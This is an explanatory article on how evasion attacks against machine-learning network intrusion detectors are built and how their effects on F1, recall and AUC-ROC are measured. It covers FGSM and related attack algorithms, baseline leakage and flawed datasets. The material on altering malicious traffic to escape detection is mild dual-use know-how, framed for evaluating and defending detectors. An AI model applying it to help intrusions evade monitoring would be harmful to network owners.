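# Adversarial attacks on network intrusion detection models: how drops in F1, recall and AUC-ROC are measured and interpreted

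## How learned intrusion detectors work, and how they are attacked and scored

A network intrusion detection system (NIDS) is software that monitors network traffic and raises an alarm when it detects a possible attack. Traditional systems compare traffic with a list of known attack patterns. A learned detector instead uses a machine-learning model that learns the statistical differences between benign and malicious activity from recorded traffic. An attacker can alter malicious traffic until the model classifies it as benign. Researchers call this an evasion attack when the alteration happens after the model has been trained.

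Researchers report the damage from an attack as a fall in a detection score. In *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain*, Alatwi and Morisset (2021) describe an experiment in which Apruzzese and colleagues trained three classifiers on CTU-13, a collection of botnet traffic. The classifiers detected between 93% and 97% of the malicious samples. The team then added random amounts to each connection's duration, byte count and packet count, and detection fell to between 31% and 34%. It is harder to tell whether detection would fall as far on a real network, because that depends on the traffic used for training and testing, whether connections with the altered values could exist, which samples were counted and where the alarm threshold was set.

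### From packets to an alarm

Computers exchange data in packets, short messages that each carry a header (addresses, ports, length, control flags) and usually some content. For most detectors in this literature, a separate program first groups the packets of one conversation between two machines into a flow and writes a summary record of it. The detector takes this record as input instead of the individual packets.

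The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *CSE-CIC-IDS2018 on AWS* describes how CICFlowMeter, the program behind several public datasets, groups packets into flows. The first packet sets the "forward" direction, and packets travelling the other way are "backward". TCP opens and closes connections explicitly, so a TCP flow normally ends when a packet with the FIN flag closes the connection. UDP has no such closing, so a UDP flow ends after a timeout that the user sets, such as 600 seconds. CICFlowMeter then computes more than 80 numbers, called features, for each flow, many of them separately for each direction. They include duration, packet and byte counts, packet sizes, gaps between packets, and counts of control flags.

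Suppose a client sends 6 packets totalling 900 bytes, a server answers with 4 packets totalling 5,000 bytes, and the exchange lasts 2 seconds. The record will show a mean forward packet size of 150 bytes, a rate of 5 packets per second and a rate of 2,950 bytes per second. If the client sends one more packet of 100 bytes without lengthening the exchange, at least five features change together: the forward packet count rises to 7, the forward byte total rises to 1,000, the mean forward packet size drops to about 143 bytes, and the two rates rise to 5.5 packets and 3,000 bytes per second.

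An attack in traffic space changes the packets, and the features are then recalculated from them. Many experiments instead work in feature space, editing the feature values directly. Such an edit can raise the packet count without changing the rates, producing a record that might not be possible in real traffic.

Developers usually rescale the features before the model reads them. Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, used min-max normalisation, which maps every feature to the range from 0 to 1:

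scaled value = (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

Scaling features to a range of 0 to 1 affects what an attack budget means, because researchers often state the budget, the largest allowed change, in scaled units. If durations in the data run from 0 to 120 seconds, a change of 0.05 is 6 seconds. If a single two-hour connection stretches the range to 7,200 seconds, the same 0.05 is 6 minutes.

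The model uses the scaled features to compute a score, which can often be read as an estimated probability that the flow is malicious. The detector raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold. An attacker therefore does not need to make a flow look perfectly ordinary. If the threshold is 0.5, lowering the score from 0.97 to 0.49 is enough to avoid an alarm.

### Signatures, classifiers and anomaly detectors

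Signature-based detection looks for recognisable traces of earlier attacks. According to *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues, 2024), it typically produces few false alarms but misses uncatalogued attacks, and its signatures need constant updating. Learned detection is meant to catch uncatalogued attacks as well.

There are two common types of learned intrusion detector. A supervised classifier trains on flows labelled benign or malicious and fits a boundary between the two groups. An anomaly detector models ordinary behaviour and scores each new flow by how far it departs from that model. It can catch a new type of attack if the attack looks unusual, but it also raises alarms on harmless but unusual traffic, and Ennaji and colleagues note its higher rate of false positives.

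Many papers use these terms more loosely and call any detector that is not signature-based "anomaly-based". Alatawi introduces machine-learning detectors under that name, yet the fifteen models in the experiments are classifiers trained on labelled attack and normal records. The difference matters for evasion because an attacker has to cross a boundary between two learned classes to evade a classifier, but has to make the altered traffic resemble what the network normally carries to evade an anomaly detector.

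*Network Intrusion Datasets* (Goldschmidt and Chudá, 2025) reports that only a fraction of real-world monitoring teams relied on machine learning in the early 2020s, partly because errors can have serious consequences and every network has its own traffic patterns. Most published score drops therefore come from laboratory models trained on a small number of public datasets.

### The public datasets

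Real traffic contains addresses and message contents that its owners cannot easily share. Most public datasets therefore come from testbeds, where researchers generate both the ordinary traffic and the attacks. Goldschmidt and Chudá reviewed 89 of them. Six recur in the evidence on evasion:

- **NSL-KDD** (2009) is a cleaned version of the much older KDD'99 data, without its many duplicate records. It describes each connection by 41 features, as IEEE's *NSL-KDD* explains, and the University of New Brunswick, which produced it, concedes that it may not represent real networks perfectly.
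- **UNSW-NB15** combines real normal activity with nine types of synthetic attack. Moustafa (2019), in *The UNSW-NB15 dataset*, gives 49 features including the label, and UNSW counts 2,540,044 records.
- **CIC-IDS2017** covers five days in July 2017, the first of them free of attacks. For the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *Intrusion detection evaluation dataset (CIC-IDS2017)*, software imitated the behaviour of 25 users to produce the benign background.
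- **CSE-CIC-IDS2018** is a larger exercise on Amazon's cloud, with 50 attacking machines and a mock organisation of 420 machines and 30 servers.
- **NF-UQ-NIDS** merges several earlier datasets into one format based on NetFlow, a standard for flow records. Alatawi gives its size as 11,994,893 records, 23% of them attacks, in twenty categories.
- **ACI-IoT-2023**, from the Army Cyber Institute's *ACI IoT Network Traffic Dataset 2023*, holds wired and wireless traffic that Nack, McKenzie and Bastian (2024), in *ACI-IoT-2023*, captured from physical smart devices in an emulated home.

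The same traffic can reach a detector in different forms. For instance, the University of Queensland's *Machine Learning-Based NIDS Datasets* include UNSW-NB15 converted to NetFlow records. Goldschmidt and Chudá found feature sets ranging from 10 or 15 entries to more than 100, with no agreed standard. An attack that works by changing one feature can't work on a format that omits it. The labels also need some caution. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity labeled its 2018 data using the attack schedule, addresses, ports and protocol, which leaves room for errors even without an adversary.

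### Evasion and what the attacker knows

Evasion is older than deep learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Alhajjar, Maxwell and Bastian, 2020) traces the idea to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues fooled spam filters by changing the text of emails. The term "adversarial example" followed in 2013, after Szegedy and colleagues found that an imperceptible change to an image could make a neural network misclassify it.

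Alhajjar and colleagues distinguish evasion from poisoning by when the attack happens. A poisoning attacker corrupts the model by tampering with its training data, while an evading attacker changes only the input to a model that is already trained. This makes evasion convenient to measure, since an experimenter can run the same trained detector on unaltered and altered traffic and compare the scores.

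The size of the difference depends heavily on what the attacker knows. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) ranked attackers by their knowledge and access. The strongest has the training data and the complete network. The next has only the network and its weights, followed by one who has similar training data but not the model, one who can submit inputs and see the outputs, and one who has only a collection of past inputs and outputs. Studies of intrusion detection mostly use three situations from this range.

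In the white-box setting, the attacker knows everything about the model and can calculate how each feature affects the score. Few real intruders have that access, but the setting is useful as a severe test.

In the transfer setting, the attacker trains a substitute model, uses it to compute altered samples, and then tries them on the real target. This works because different models often make the same mistakes, but it is usually less effective than an attack with direct access to the target. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained an image classifier for robustness and found that the same network kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attacks and more than 64% against transfer attacks.

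In the query setting, the attacker sees only the detector's outputs, which may include the score or just the final label. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, treat attacks that need only the label as the more practical threat. An attacker targeting a NIDS may not see even the label, since alarms normally go to the defender. Alatwi and Morisset describe an attacker who infers the outcome from whether the network acknowledges the traffic. This feedback is slow and noisy, and a burst of nearly identical attempts could itself attract attention.

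"Black-box" can refer to either of the last two situations. It can also mean that the attacker cannot query the target at all, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) prefer to call "no-box" in *ZOO*. A description of the access the attacker had in an experiment is therefore more informative than the label.

### The standard attack algorithms

Most studies take their attacks from image recognition. The simplest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

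x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the row of features, y its true label and θ the model's parameters. J is the loss, the measure of error that the model is trained to reduce. The gradient ∇ₓ J gives the rate at which the loss grows as each feature increases, and "sign" keeps only whether that rate is positive or negative. For a malicious flow, FGSM moves every feature that affects the loss by exactly ε, the perturbation budget, in the direction that makes the flow look less malicious to the model.

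Small steps suffice because they add up across features. Goodfellow and colleagues show that in a linear model with n features and weights of average size m, the weighted sum shifts by εmn. Suppose a logistic regression detector has 80 features with an average weight of 0.5, and ε = 0.05, so no feature moves by more than a twentieth of its range. The sum then moves by 0.05 × 0.5 × 80 = 2, which is enough to lower a flow's malicious probability from 0.82 to 0.38. On a task of telling handwritten 3s from 7s, the error rate of a logistic regression model rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25.

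The other common attacks depart from FGSM in these ways:

- **Projected gradient descent (PGD)** takes many smaller steps instead of one, recalculates the gradient each time and, as Mądry and colleagues formulate it, pulls the result back into the allowed region whenever it strays outside.
- **The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA)** changes only the few features with the most influence on the output; in the original image experiments, Papernot and colleagues altered 4% of the features on average and succeeded 97% of the time.
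- **Carlini-Wagner (C&W)**, from Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, searches for the smallest change that flips the decision, where FGSM spends a fixed budget.
- **ZOO** does without access to the gradient and estimates it from the scores that the target returns for pairs of slightly different inputs.
- **HopSkipJump** needs only the predicted label: it finds the boundary between the classes by binary search and works out a direction from the labels of random points nearby.

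Finding the smallest change requires a measure of distance, and Carlini and Wagner built a version of their attack for each of three. L₀ counts the features that changed, L₂ is the straight-line distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any one feature, which is what ε limits in FGSM. For images, these distances roughly approximate what a person would notice, but nobody looks at flow records that way. The plain algorithms also don't account for three properties of network features that Alhajjar and colleagues point out: they may be binary or categorical, they depend on one another, and some are outside the attacker's control.

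Query attacks can also need far fewer model evaluations on flows than on images. Chen and colleagues calculated that ZOO would need 536,406 evaluations to estimate one full gradient for a large image classifier, two for every input value. By the same arithmetic, a flow with 80 features needs 160. Attacks that seem impractical on images can therefore be practical on flows, at least in experiments where the detector returns an output for every query.

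An attack designed to query its target can also be used as a transfer attack. Alatawi ran eight attacks, including the query-based ZOO and HopSkipJump, against a neural network serving as the substitute, then tested the resulting samples on the other fourteen models. The success rates on those fourteen do not show what an attacker could achieve with ZOO or HopSkipJump by querying the models directly. Carlini and Wagner observe that attacks can only put an upper bound on a model's robustness, and that the bound may be useless if the attacks often fail, so a small drop in a detector's scores can mean either that the detector is robust or that the attack was weak.

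### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

All of the threshold-based scores come from four counts, which together form the confusion matrix. By convention "positive" means malicious. Imagine a detector that meets 1,000 malicious and 9,000 benign flows, none of them altered:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Malicious** | 900 true positives (TP) | 100 false negatives (FN) |
| **Benign** | 90 false positives (FP) | 8,910 true negatives (TN) |

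The standard metrics follow directly:

- Recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 900 / 1,000 = 0.90
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 900 / 990 ≈ 0.91
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) ≈ 0.90
- False positive rate (FPR) = FP / (FP + TN) = 90 / 9,000 = 0.01

Accuracy would be 98% here, but a detector that never raised an alarm would still reach 90%, so accuracy is not very informative when most traffic is benign. Recall and the FPR are each calculated from one row of the table, so they don't depend on the proportion of malicious traffic. Precision uses both rows and does depend on that proportion, as does F1, which is calculated from precision and recall. In an example from Goldschmidt and Chudá, a detector with a recall of 99% and an FPR of 1% receives one malicious sample for every hundred benign ones. It produces 100 false alarms for every 99 correct ones, so its precision is just under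 0.50.

Evasion attacks have a metric of their own, the attack success rate (ASR):

ASR = altered malicious samples classified as benign / altered malicious samples

Suppose the attacker alters all 1,000 malicious flows and the detector classifies 400 of them as benign. The ASR is 0.40, and recall on the altered flows is 0.60. But the detector had missed 100 of the original flows before the attack. If those 100 are among the 400, the attack caused it to miss 300 of the 900 flows it had previously caught, a success rate of 0.33. Alatawi divides by all adversarial samples, as in the formula, while other studies count only the samples that the detector caught before the attack.

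The last common metric, AUC-ROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious sample receives a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one.

### From an attack to a reported drop

In Alatawi's experiments, a linear classifier trained by stochastic gradient descent detected 82% of malicious samples on clean data and 73% on the attacked test set, yet its macro F1, the average of the two classes' F1 scores, rose from 0.76 to 0.77. This happened because Alatawi added 205,224 altered samples to the 230,879 original attack samples instead of replacing any, which raised the malicious share of the test set from 18% to about 30%. The number of false alarms stayed the same while the number of correct alarms grew, so precision improved enough to outweigh the loss in recall.

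An evaluator makes decisions of this kind all along the way from the attack to the published figure, and each can enlarge or shrink the drop:

1. The choice of dataset, the split between training and test data and the quality of the labels fix the clean baseline, and with it how far a score can fall.
2. The attack works on packets or on features, within some budget and under some constraints, and these determine whether the altered traffic could exist.
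3. The attacked test set may hold altered samples only or a mixture with unaltered ones, and recall, F1 and ASR respond differently to the mixture.
4. The threshold converts scores into alarms, so a detector can lose recall while its AUC-ROC hardly changes, or the reverse.
5. Replaying, rescaling or re-recording traffic may shift the features with no adversary involved, and without a no-attack control that shift counts as damage from the attack.
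6. Comparing studies, testing a defence and deciding on deployment all start from the resulting number and carry over whatever the earlier steps put into it.

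## Setting a trustworthy baseline before the attack

Any error in the clean score carries over into the reported drop. Suppose a detector catches 99% of the malicious flows in its test set but would catch only 75% of attacks recorded on another day. An evasion attack then lowers its recall to 50%. The study reports a loss of 49 points, but 24 of them came from the test flows' resemblance to the training flows rather than from an ability to detect attacks. Almost any change to the test flows could have removed that resemblance.

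The error can also make the measured drop too small. If every malicious flow comes from one address and the model has learned that address, it can still use it to detect the flows after an attack that changes only packet sizes. The scores before and after the attack are then both too high.

Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, list ten pitfalls that distort results in this field. Two are problems with the data, which may not represent real traffic or may be wrongly labelled. Three arise in training, when information from the test set reaches the model, when artefacts unrelated to security separate the classes, or when researchers tune settings on the test data. Three arise in evaluation, when researchers omit a comparison with simpler methods, use unsuitable metrics or ignore how rare attacks are. The last two are testing only in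 the laboratory and using a threat model that ignores attacks on the detector itself.

Arp and colleagues looked for these pitfalls in 30 papers from leading security conferences. Unrepresentative samples at least partly affected 90% of the papers, and leakage from the test set affected 73%. Every paper had at least three of the ten pitfalls. Only four papers deal with network intrusion, so the percentages describe security research in general.

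### Flows from one campaign on both sides of the split

To measure a clean baseline, an evaluator trains the model on one part of a dataset and tests it on the rest. Many datasets have no official split, as Goldschmidt and Chudá note, so each team makes its own, often by assigning flows at random. Random assignment works well for independent records, but flows are not independent. A single run of a password-guessing tool (a campaign) may open thousands of nearly identical connections. If 70% of them go into the training set and 30% into the test set, the model only has to recognise more of the same run. This is a form of data leakage, in which information about the test data reaches the model during training.

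Leakage can also happen in less obvious ways. Some detectors read flows in windows of, for example, 20 at a time. If each window starts five flows after the previous one, neighbouring windows share 15 flows, and splitting the data between them puts those 15 in both the training and test sets. *ST-GAT* (2026) describes a detector that avoids this problem by using windows that do not overlap. Scaling the features before the split also causes leakage, because the minimum and maximum are then calculated from data that includes the test flows.

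Campos (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, measured how far scores fall when each campaign is kept entirely within either the training set or the test set. Campos first followed the usual procedure on CIC-IDS2017, with a shuffled 70/30 split, default settings and two classes, benign and malicious. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, reached an F1 of 0.997, the same figure Elmrabit and colleagues published in 2020.

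Campos then trained on all campaigns but one, tested on the remaining one, and repeated this for each campaign. Public datasets rarely identify campaigns, so for some attacks Campos used the day of recording instead. These tests used random forests and XGBoost, which builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Campos also trained on one year's dataset and tested on the other's. For the campaign tests, the table gives the best result among four tree depths.

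| Training and test data | Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017, random split | Random forest | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| CIC-IDS2017, by campaign | Random forest | 0.813 | 0.382 | 0.519 |
| | XGBoost | 0.801 | 0.474 | 0.596 |
| Corrected CIC-IDS2017, by campaign | Random forest | 0.922 | 0.888 | 0.905 |
| | XGBoost | 0.989 | 0.912 | 0.949 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018, by campaign | Random forest | 0.870 | 0.686 | 0.767 |
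| | XGBoost | 0.896 | 0.429 | 0.580 |
| Trained on 2017, tested on 2018 | Random forest | 0.897 | 0.683 | 0.776 |
| | XGBoost | 0.996 | 0.235 | 0.381 |
| Trained on 2018, tested on 2017 | Random forest | 0.538 | 0.401 | 0.459 |
| | XGBoost | 0.256 | 0.295 | 0.274 |

On the original CIC-IDS2017, even the best model in the campaign test found fewer than half of the malicious flows, none of which had been altered.

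### Why leakage does not account for the whole gap

Leakage may not explain the whole drop in F1 from 0.997 to 0.596, because several other things changed along with the split. The first figure is for a random forest and the second is for XGBoost, which Campos did not test on the random split. The random forest's F1 fell from 0.997 to 0.519. Campos also tuned the later models with a grid search, which tries out combinations of settings, and balanced the training data by discarding benign flows. Both steps would normally help a detector find attacks, so they probably did not cause the low recall. The cap on tree depth is a more likely cause. The forest's F1 rose from 0.289 at a depth of 3 to 0.519 at a depth of 10, the largest depth tested, and default settings usually impose no cap.

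The attack tools probably matter more. CIC-IDS2017 contains almost no repeated attacks. Its five denial-of-service campaigns, which try to overload a server, used five different tools, and its two password-guessing campaigns targeted two different services. Campos merged each group under one label so that some examples of each category would remain for training, but the model had still never seen the tool it was tested on. The result therefore reflects both the loss of near-copies from the same run and the difficulty of detecting a new tool.

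Campos regards this as a conservative test of whether a model can generalise across a category of attack. That is fair, but it is an awkward baseline for an evasion study, because an attacker does not need to disguise traffic that the detector already misses. A new run of an attack tool already seen in training would be more useful, but CIC-IDS2017 can hardly provide one.

### Faulty flows and wrong labels

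Part of the problem is in the records themselves. In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021) examined the original packets of CIC-IDS2017 and the source code of CICFlowMeter. They found that the program wrongly ended a TCP flow at the first FIN flag. Under the TCP specification, the flag only means that one side has finished sending, and the connection ends once both sides have sent one. The program put the remaining packets, usually just two, into a second flow with the same label as the first. These extra flows made up 25.9% of the dataset. They contain no attack, but their features vary with the tool that opened the connection, and a random forest learned to use those features to distinguish the classes.

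The labels were similarly weak because the dataset's makers had assigned them by address and time window alone. Any connection between attacker and victim during an attack counted as malicious, even if it failed or carried no data. After Engelen and colleagues repaired the flows and separated out the empty ones, the number of botnet flows fell from 1,956 to 738 and cross-site scripting flows from 652 to 27. They also found a flaw that relabelling cannot fix in DoS Hulk, the largest attack class. The attack depends on keeping connections open, but the tool used to generate it sent requests for the server to close each one.

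Such errors barely change overall scores. On a random 75/25 split, the weighted average F1 was 0.99 both before and after the repairs, while F1 for the botnet class rose from 0.60 to 0.99. On the original data, the forest identified botnet traffic by packets with the RST flag, which in this data marked failed connections, so an evasion attack on those flows would have measured how well an attacker can disguise a failed connection.

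Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022), in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, extended the audit to CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and found errors in how the attacks were run as well as in the features, labels and documentation. Their instructions for rebuilding the data, in *CNS2022 Code* (2022), include deleting a capture file that contains the previous day's traffic and would produce duplicate flows. According to *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (2024), even the patched CICFlowMeter lacks an active timeout, the rule by which standard flow meters cut a long connection into several records. A detector on a real network would therefore receive input somewhat different from the repaired data.

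When Campos ran the campaign test on Liu and colleagues' version of CIC-IDS2017, the best F1 was 0.949, up from 0.596 on the original data. The denial-of-service tools were as new to the model as before, so their newness alone cannot explain the lower score. Faulty records in the original data probably explain much of it.

This comparison is also confounded. Campos kept only successful attacks from the corrected data, which leaves out the failed connections that had confused Engelen and colleagues' classifier. The labels differ as well, because Campos merged port scans, which probe a machine for open services, with infiltration attacks. By Engelen and colleagues' count, the original data had 158,842 port-scan flows and only 36 infiltration flows, so a model tested on the port scans had almost no other examples of the merged class to train on. Campos's multiclass model recognised none of it.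 In the corrected data, the class has 230,869 flows from three campaigns instead of two, which left more to train on. Campos does not give a random-split score on the corrected data, which would help to show how much leakage is left.

Correcting a dataset does not remove its duplicates. Engelen and colleagues' final version has 159,023 port-scan flows. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) removed exact duplicates and flows with conflicting labels from a corrected release, which left only 7,695 port-scan flows. A random split of the full set would often put copies of the same record in both the training and test sets.

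### Training on one network and testing on another

The transfer between the 2017 and 2018 datasets rules out shared campaigns altogether. Campos used only the features and labels that the two have in common. When trained on 2017 data and tested on 2018 data, the random forest scored 0.776 and XGBoost 0.381. A fall from 0.997 to 0.381 would look like a severe vulnerability in an attack paper, so natural drops like this are a useful comparison for attacks.

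The two models' precision and recall imply that the random forest raised an alarm on about 11% of benign flows and XGBoost on about 0.1%. Some of XGBoost's disadvantage may therefore come from a stricter alarm threshold rather than from what it had learned.

The mix of traffic also inflates the forest's scores. Campos had cut the benign flows in the 2018 data from about 13.5 million to 2 million, leaving a dataset that was 58% malicious. With all the benign flows and the same false positive rate, the forest's precision would fall from 0.90 to about 0.56 and its F1 to about 0.62. The forest did about as well on 2018 data after training on 2017 data as it did in the campaign test within the 2018 data, so testing on another network is not always harder.

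### Features that identify the recording

Separating campaigns does not help when they all share a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the dataset but has little to do with the attack. On UNSW-NB15, Campos's random forest reached 99.3% balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of benign and malicious flows classified correctly, even with campaigns kept apart. Flood (2025) reports a likely reason in *Enhancing Trust in NIDS*, which is that two features, the protocol and the time to live, separate benign from malicious traffic in that dataset with 98% accuracy. The time to live is a counter in each packet whose starting value depends on the sender's operating system, and the attacks in the testbed involved a different mix of systems from the benign traffic.

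Shortcuts also distort the measurement of evasion. Flood gave malicious UNSW-NB15 flows the protocol and time-to-live values of benign traffic, and the flows evaded every model tested. AJSMA, a published variant of the Jacobian-based attack, succeeded 79% of the time when transferred between neural networks and 17% of the time against decision trees. Flood could not reproduce the original evaluation exactly, but if changing two features is enough to evade every model, the dataset cannot be used to tell which attack method is better.

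Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, studied shortcuts by removing groups of features (ablation). Their dataset has 3.6 million flows from an Internet of Things network, recorded in 126 sessions plus a separate body of benign traffic. Outside one attack category, a single machine sent 99.5% of the attack flows, and each type of attack had its own recording period. They did not divide any session between training and test data, and they repeated each test with three random seeds. The table shows macro F1 in percent, with the standard deviation across seeds.

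| Model | All 75 features | Without addresses | Flow behaviour only | Behaviour and timestamps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 88.36 ± 6.42 | 88.07 ± 6.50 | 92.58 ± 8.18 | 99.28 ± 0.42 |
| Random forest | 89.11 ± 6.49 | 89.09 ± 6.48 | 92.59 ± 8.18 | 97.37 ± 1.17 |
| Neural network | 88.66 ± 6.42 | 88.65 ± 6.43 | 92.55 ± 8.18 | 84.07 ± 13.03 |
| Linear classifier | 89.86 ± 6.42 | 89.33 ± 6.45 | 90.62 ± 7.00 | 90.62 ± 7.00 |

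Timestamps raised the scores of both tree-based models to nearly perfect. A decision tree can first pick out the hours in which an attack ran and then examine only the flows from those hours. A linear model gives the timestamp a single weight, so it cannot isolate several separate periods, and its score did not change. Splitting the data by session did not prevent this problem, because test sessions fell in the same period as the training sessions of the same attack.

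Removing the addresses changed LightGBM's score by only 0.29 points. Removing ports and application fields as well raised it by 4.5 points, but that gain is uncertain because the standard deviation is about eight points. Three different models have the same standard deviation, 8.18, which suggests that most of the spread comes from which sessions were in the test set.

Scores for individual attacks varied much more than macro F1. In DNS beaconing, an infected device sends small periodic queries to its controller. LightGBM detected 27.78% of these flows with all features and none with behavioural features alone. Roy and Minu attribute the detections made with all features to the attacker's address. But the behaviour-only set also lacks ports and application fields, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the address.

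With addresses removed, replacing the paper's split with a random one raised LightGBM's recall from 79.65% to 93.65% but left macro F1 at 88%. On the behaviour-only features, precision fell from 86.78% to 73.44%, which suggests that extra false alarms kept F1 from rising. Leakage can thus inflate recall without inflating F1, so a drop in recall measured from that baseline may contain an error that the drop in F1 does not.

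Shortcuts and wrong labels can also combine. Flood retested CADE, a published method for detecting attack types absent from training, on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. Removing the timestamp lowered its F1 for infiltration attacks from 0.9999 to 0.0537. On corrected data, the same removal did not lower F1 for infiltration (0.9929 before, 0.9964 after), but F1 for SSH password guessing fell from 0.4968 to zero.

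### Building the baseline

An evaluator should start from a corrected version of the dataset, where one exists, and remove exact duplicates before splitting it. Arp and colleagues warn against deleting flows with doubtful labels from the test set, because this makes the test data less representative and relies on information that is not available in practice. It is safer to keep these flows and report the model's scores on them separately.

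Each campaign then goes entirely to one side of the split. Where the dataset allows it, the test campaigns should also be later than the training campaigns, because a deployed model is always trained on past traffic. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) recommends chronological splits for the same reason. A split's name is weak evidence that its two sides are separate, so the overlap should be reported too. *Shortcut in Generalization* (2026), on classifying encrypted traffic, advises recording how many source addresses, address pairs and flows the two sides share. Some of the earlier campaigns should form a validation set for tuning the model and choosing the alarm threshold. The scaling range should come from the training flows alone.

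Researchers should remove addresses, flow identifiers, source ports and absolute timestamps before training. Engelen and colleagues leave the destination port open to debate because it indicates which service a connection uses, but in a testbed it may simply reveal the one service that was attacked. Training with and without each doubtful group of features shows how far the baseline depends on it. Some shortcuts remain even after such features are removed. Campos found relatively high recall for cross-site scripting in CSE-CIC-IDS2018, although that attack is normally visible in message contents, which flow records lack. Campos suspects that the model had learned how the testbed simulated the attack.

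Comparing the model with a very simple detector is a good check for any remaining problems with the baseline. Arp and colleagues compared Kitsune, an intrusion detector built from an ensemble of neural networks, with a rule that raised an alarm when the number of packets in a ten-second window left the normal range. The test data were a recording of the Mirai botnet spreading through a small network. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the simple rule detected 99.6% of the malicious packets and Kitsune 88.2%. The infection had changed the traffic volume so much that the recording could not show whether Kitsune's complexity was useful. Flood likewise found that a random forest using three features matched LUCID, a neural network that takes 100 values per flow as input. Both reached an F1 of 0.997 on the denial-of-service traffic in CIC-IDS2017. If a simple model does this well, the evaluator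 should find out why before attacking the complex one.

The evaluator should repeat the whole procedure with several seeds, each changing both the campaigns in the test set and the model's random starting point. With a spread like the one Roy and Minu found, a five-point drop in macro F1 caused by an attack could be hard to distinguish from the differences between seeds. Comparing clean and attacked scores within each seed makes the drop easier to detect.

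Finally, the baseline needs the number of test flows and campaigns in each class, and the recall for each class. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) trained models on CIC-IDS2017 without its botnet and infiltration classes, then tested them on those two. The models detected none of the 159 malicious flows, yet weighted F1 stayed above 0.97 because 99.9% of the test set was benign. Only two of the 159 were infiltration flows, so a single flow changes that class's recall by 50 percentage points, and a drop measured on it would mean little.

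## Building attacked traffic that could exist

After measuring a clean baseline, the evaluator needs malicious flows that an attacker has altered. Editing the feature table is the quickest way to get them, because the standard attack algorithms work on rows of numbers. But a real attacker can only send packets, so an edited row represents an attack only if some sequence of packets would produce it, the attacker can send those packets, and the traffic still causes the intended harm.

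### A row that no packets could produce

The client in the earlier example sent 6 packets totalling 900 bytes. Suppose their lengths were 140, 150, 150, 150, 150 and 160 bytes, so the flow record has a mean of 150 and a maximum of 160. Suppose also that both features range from 0 to 1,500 bytes in the training data, and that a higher mean and a lower maximum make the detector more likely to classify a flow as benign. FGSM with a budget of 0.05 moves each feature by 75 bytes. The mean rises to 225 and the maximum drops to 85.

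The average of six numbers can't be larger than the largest of them, so no packets fit this row. Both values are ordinary on their own, so a check that looks at one feature at a time would accept them. Correcting the maximum is not enough, because six packets with a mean of 225 bytes must total 1,350 bytes, and FGSM changes the byte total by its own fixed step, regardless of how the mean changes.

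Other features are partly outside the attacker's control. Backward features, for example, depend on the victim's responses. An attacker can influence them, for instance by requesting a larger file, but can't set them freely.

The purpose of the attack also limits what the attacker can change. *PLAA* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a denial-of-service attack, which must maintain a high rate of packets and bytes. If the attacker lowers the rate until the flow looks benign, the server may be able to handle the load, in which case the detector has missed a flow that no longer does any damage.

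### Four constraints and a side effect

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) set out these requirements formally in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. Their "problem space" contains the real objects from which a model's features are computed, such as programs, images or, for a NIDS, network traffic. A function φ maps an object z to its features, x = φ(z). For traffic, φ has no usable inverse, because many packet sequences produce the same feature values and some combinations of feature values match no possible packet sequence. Pierazzi and colleagues call this the inverse feature-mapping problem.

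They write a feature-space attack as a search for the best change δ to the row:

δ* = arg min f(x + δ), subject to δ ⊨ Ω

Here f falls below zero once the detector classifies the flow as benign, and δ ⊨ Ω means that the change obeys a set of constraints Ω. A traffic-space attack searches for a sequence of transformations T instead, such as padding one packet and delaying another, so that the detector classifies φ(T(z)) as benign. Pierazzi and colleagues identify four kinds of constraint on T:

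- Available transformations are the changes the attacker can make. Someone who controls one infected machine can delay or pad the packets it sends, but not the packets it receives.
- Preserved semantics means that the altered object still does what the original did. No general procedure can decide this, so they define it through a suite of tests that both versions must pass. For a password-guessing attack, one test could be whether the server receives the same guesses.
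- Robustness to preprocessing means that the change survives whatever handles the input before the model does. Their examples are image compression and the removal of dead code. On a network, a firewall may drop malformed packets, and a proxy may open its own connection to the server, which erases the client's timing and packet sizes.
- Plausibility means that the object looks genuine to a person who inspects it. Researchers have mostly tested this with human judges.

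Plausibility matters less for flow records than for images, since analysts rarely read them one by one. The other three constraints apply in full.

A real change also alters features that the attacker did not mean to alter. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features. If δ is the intended change and η the side effect, the detector receives

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

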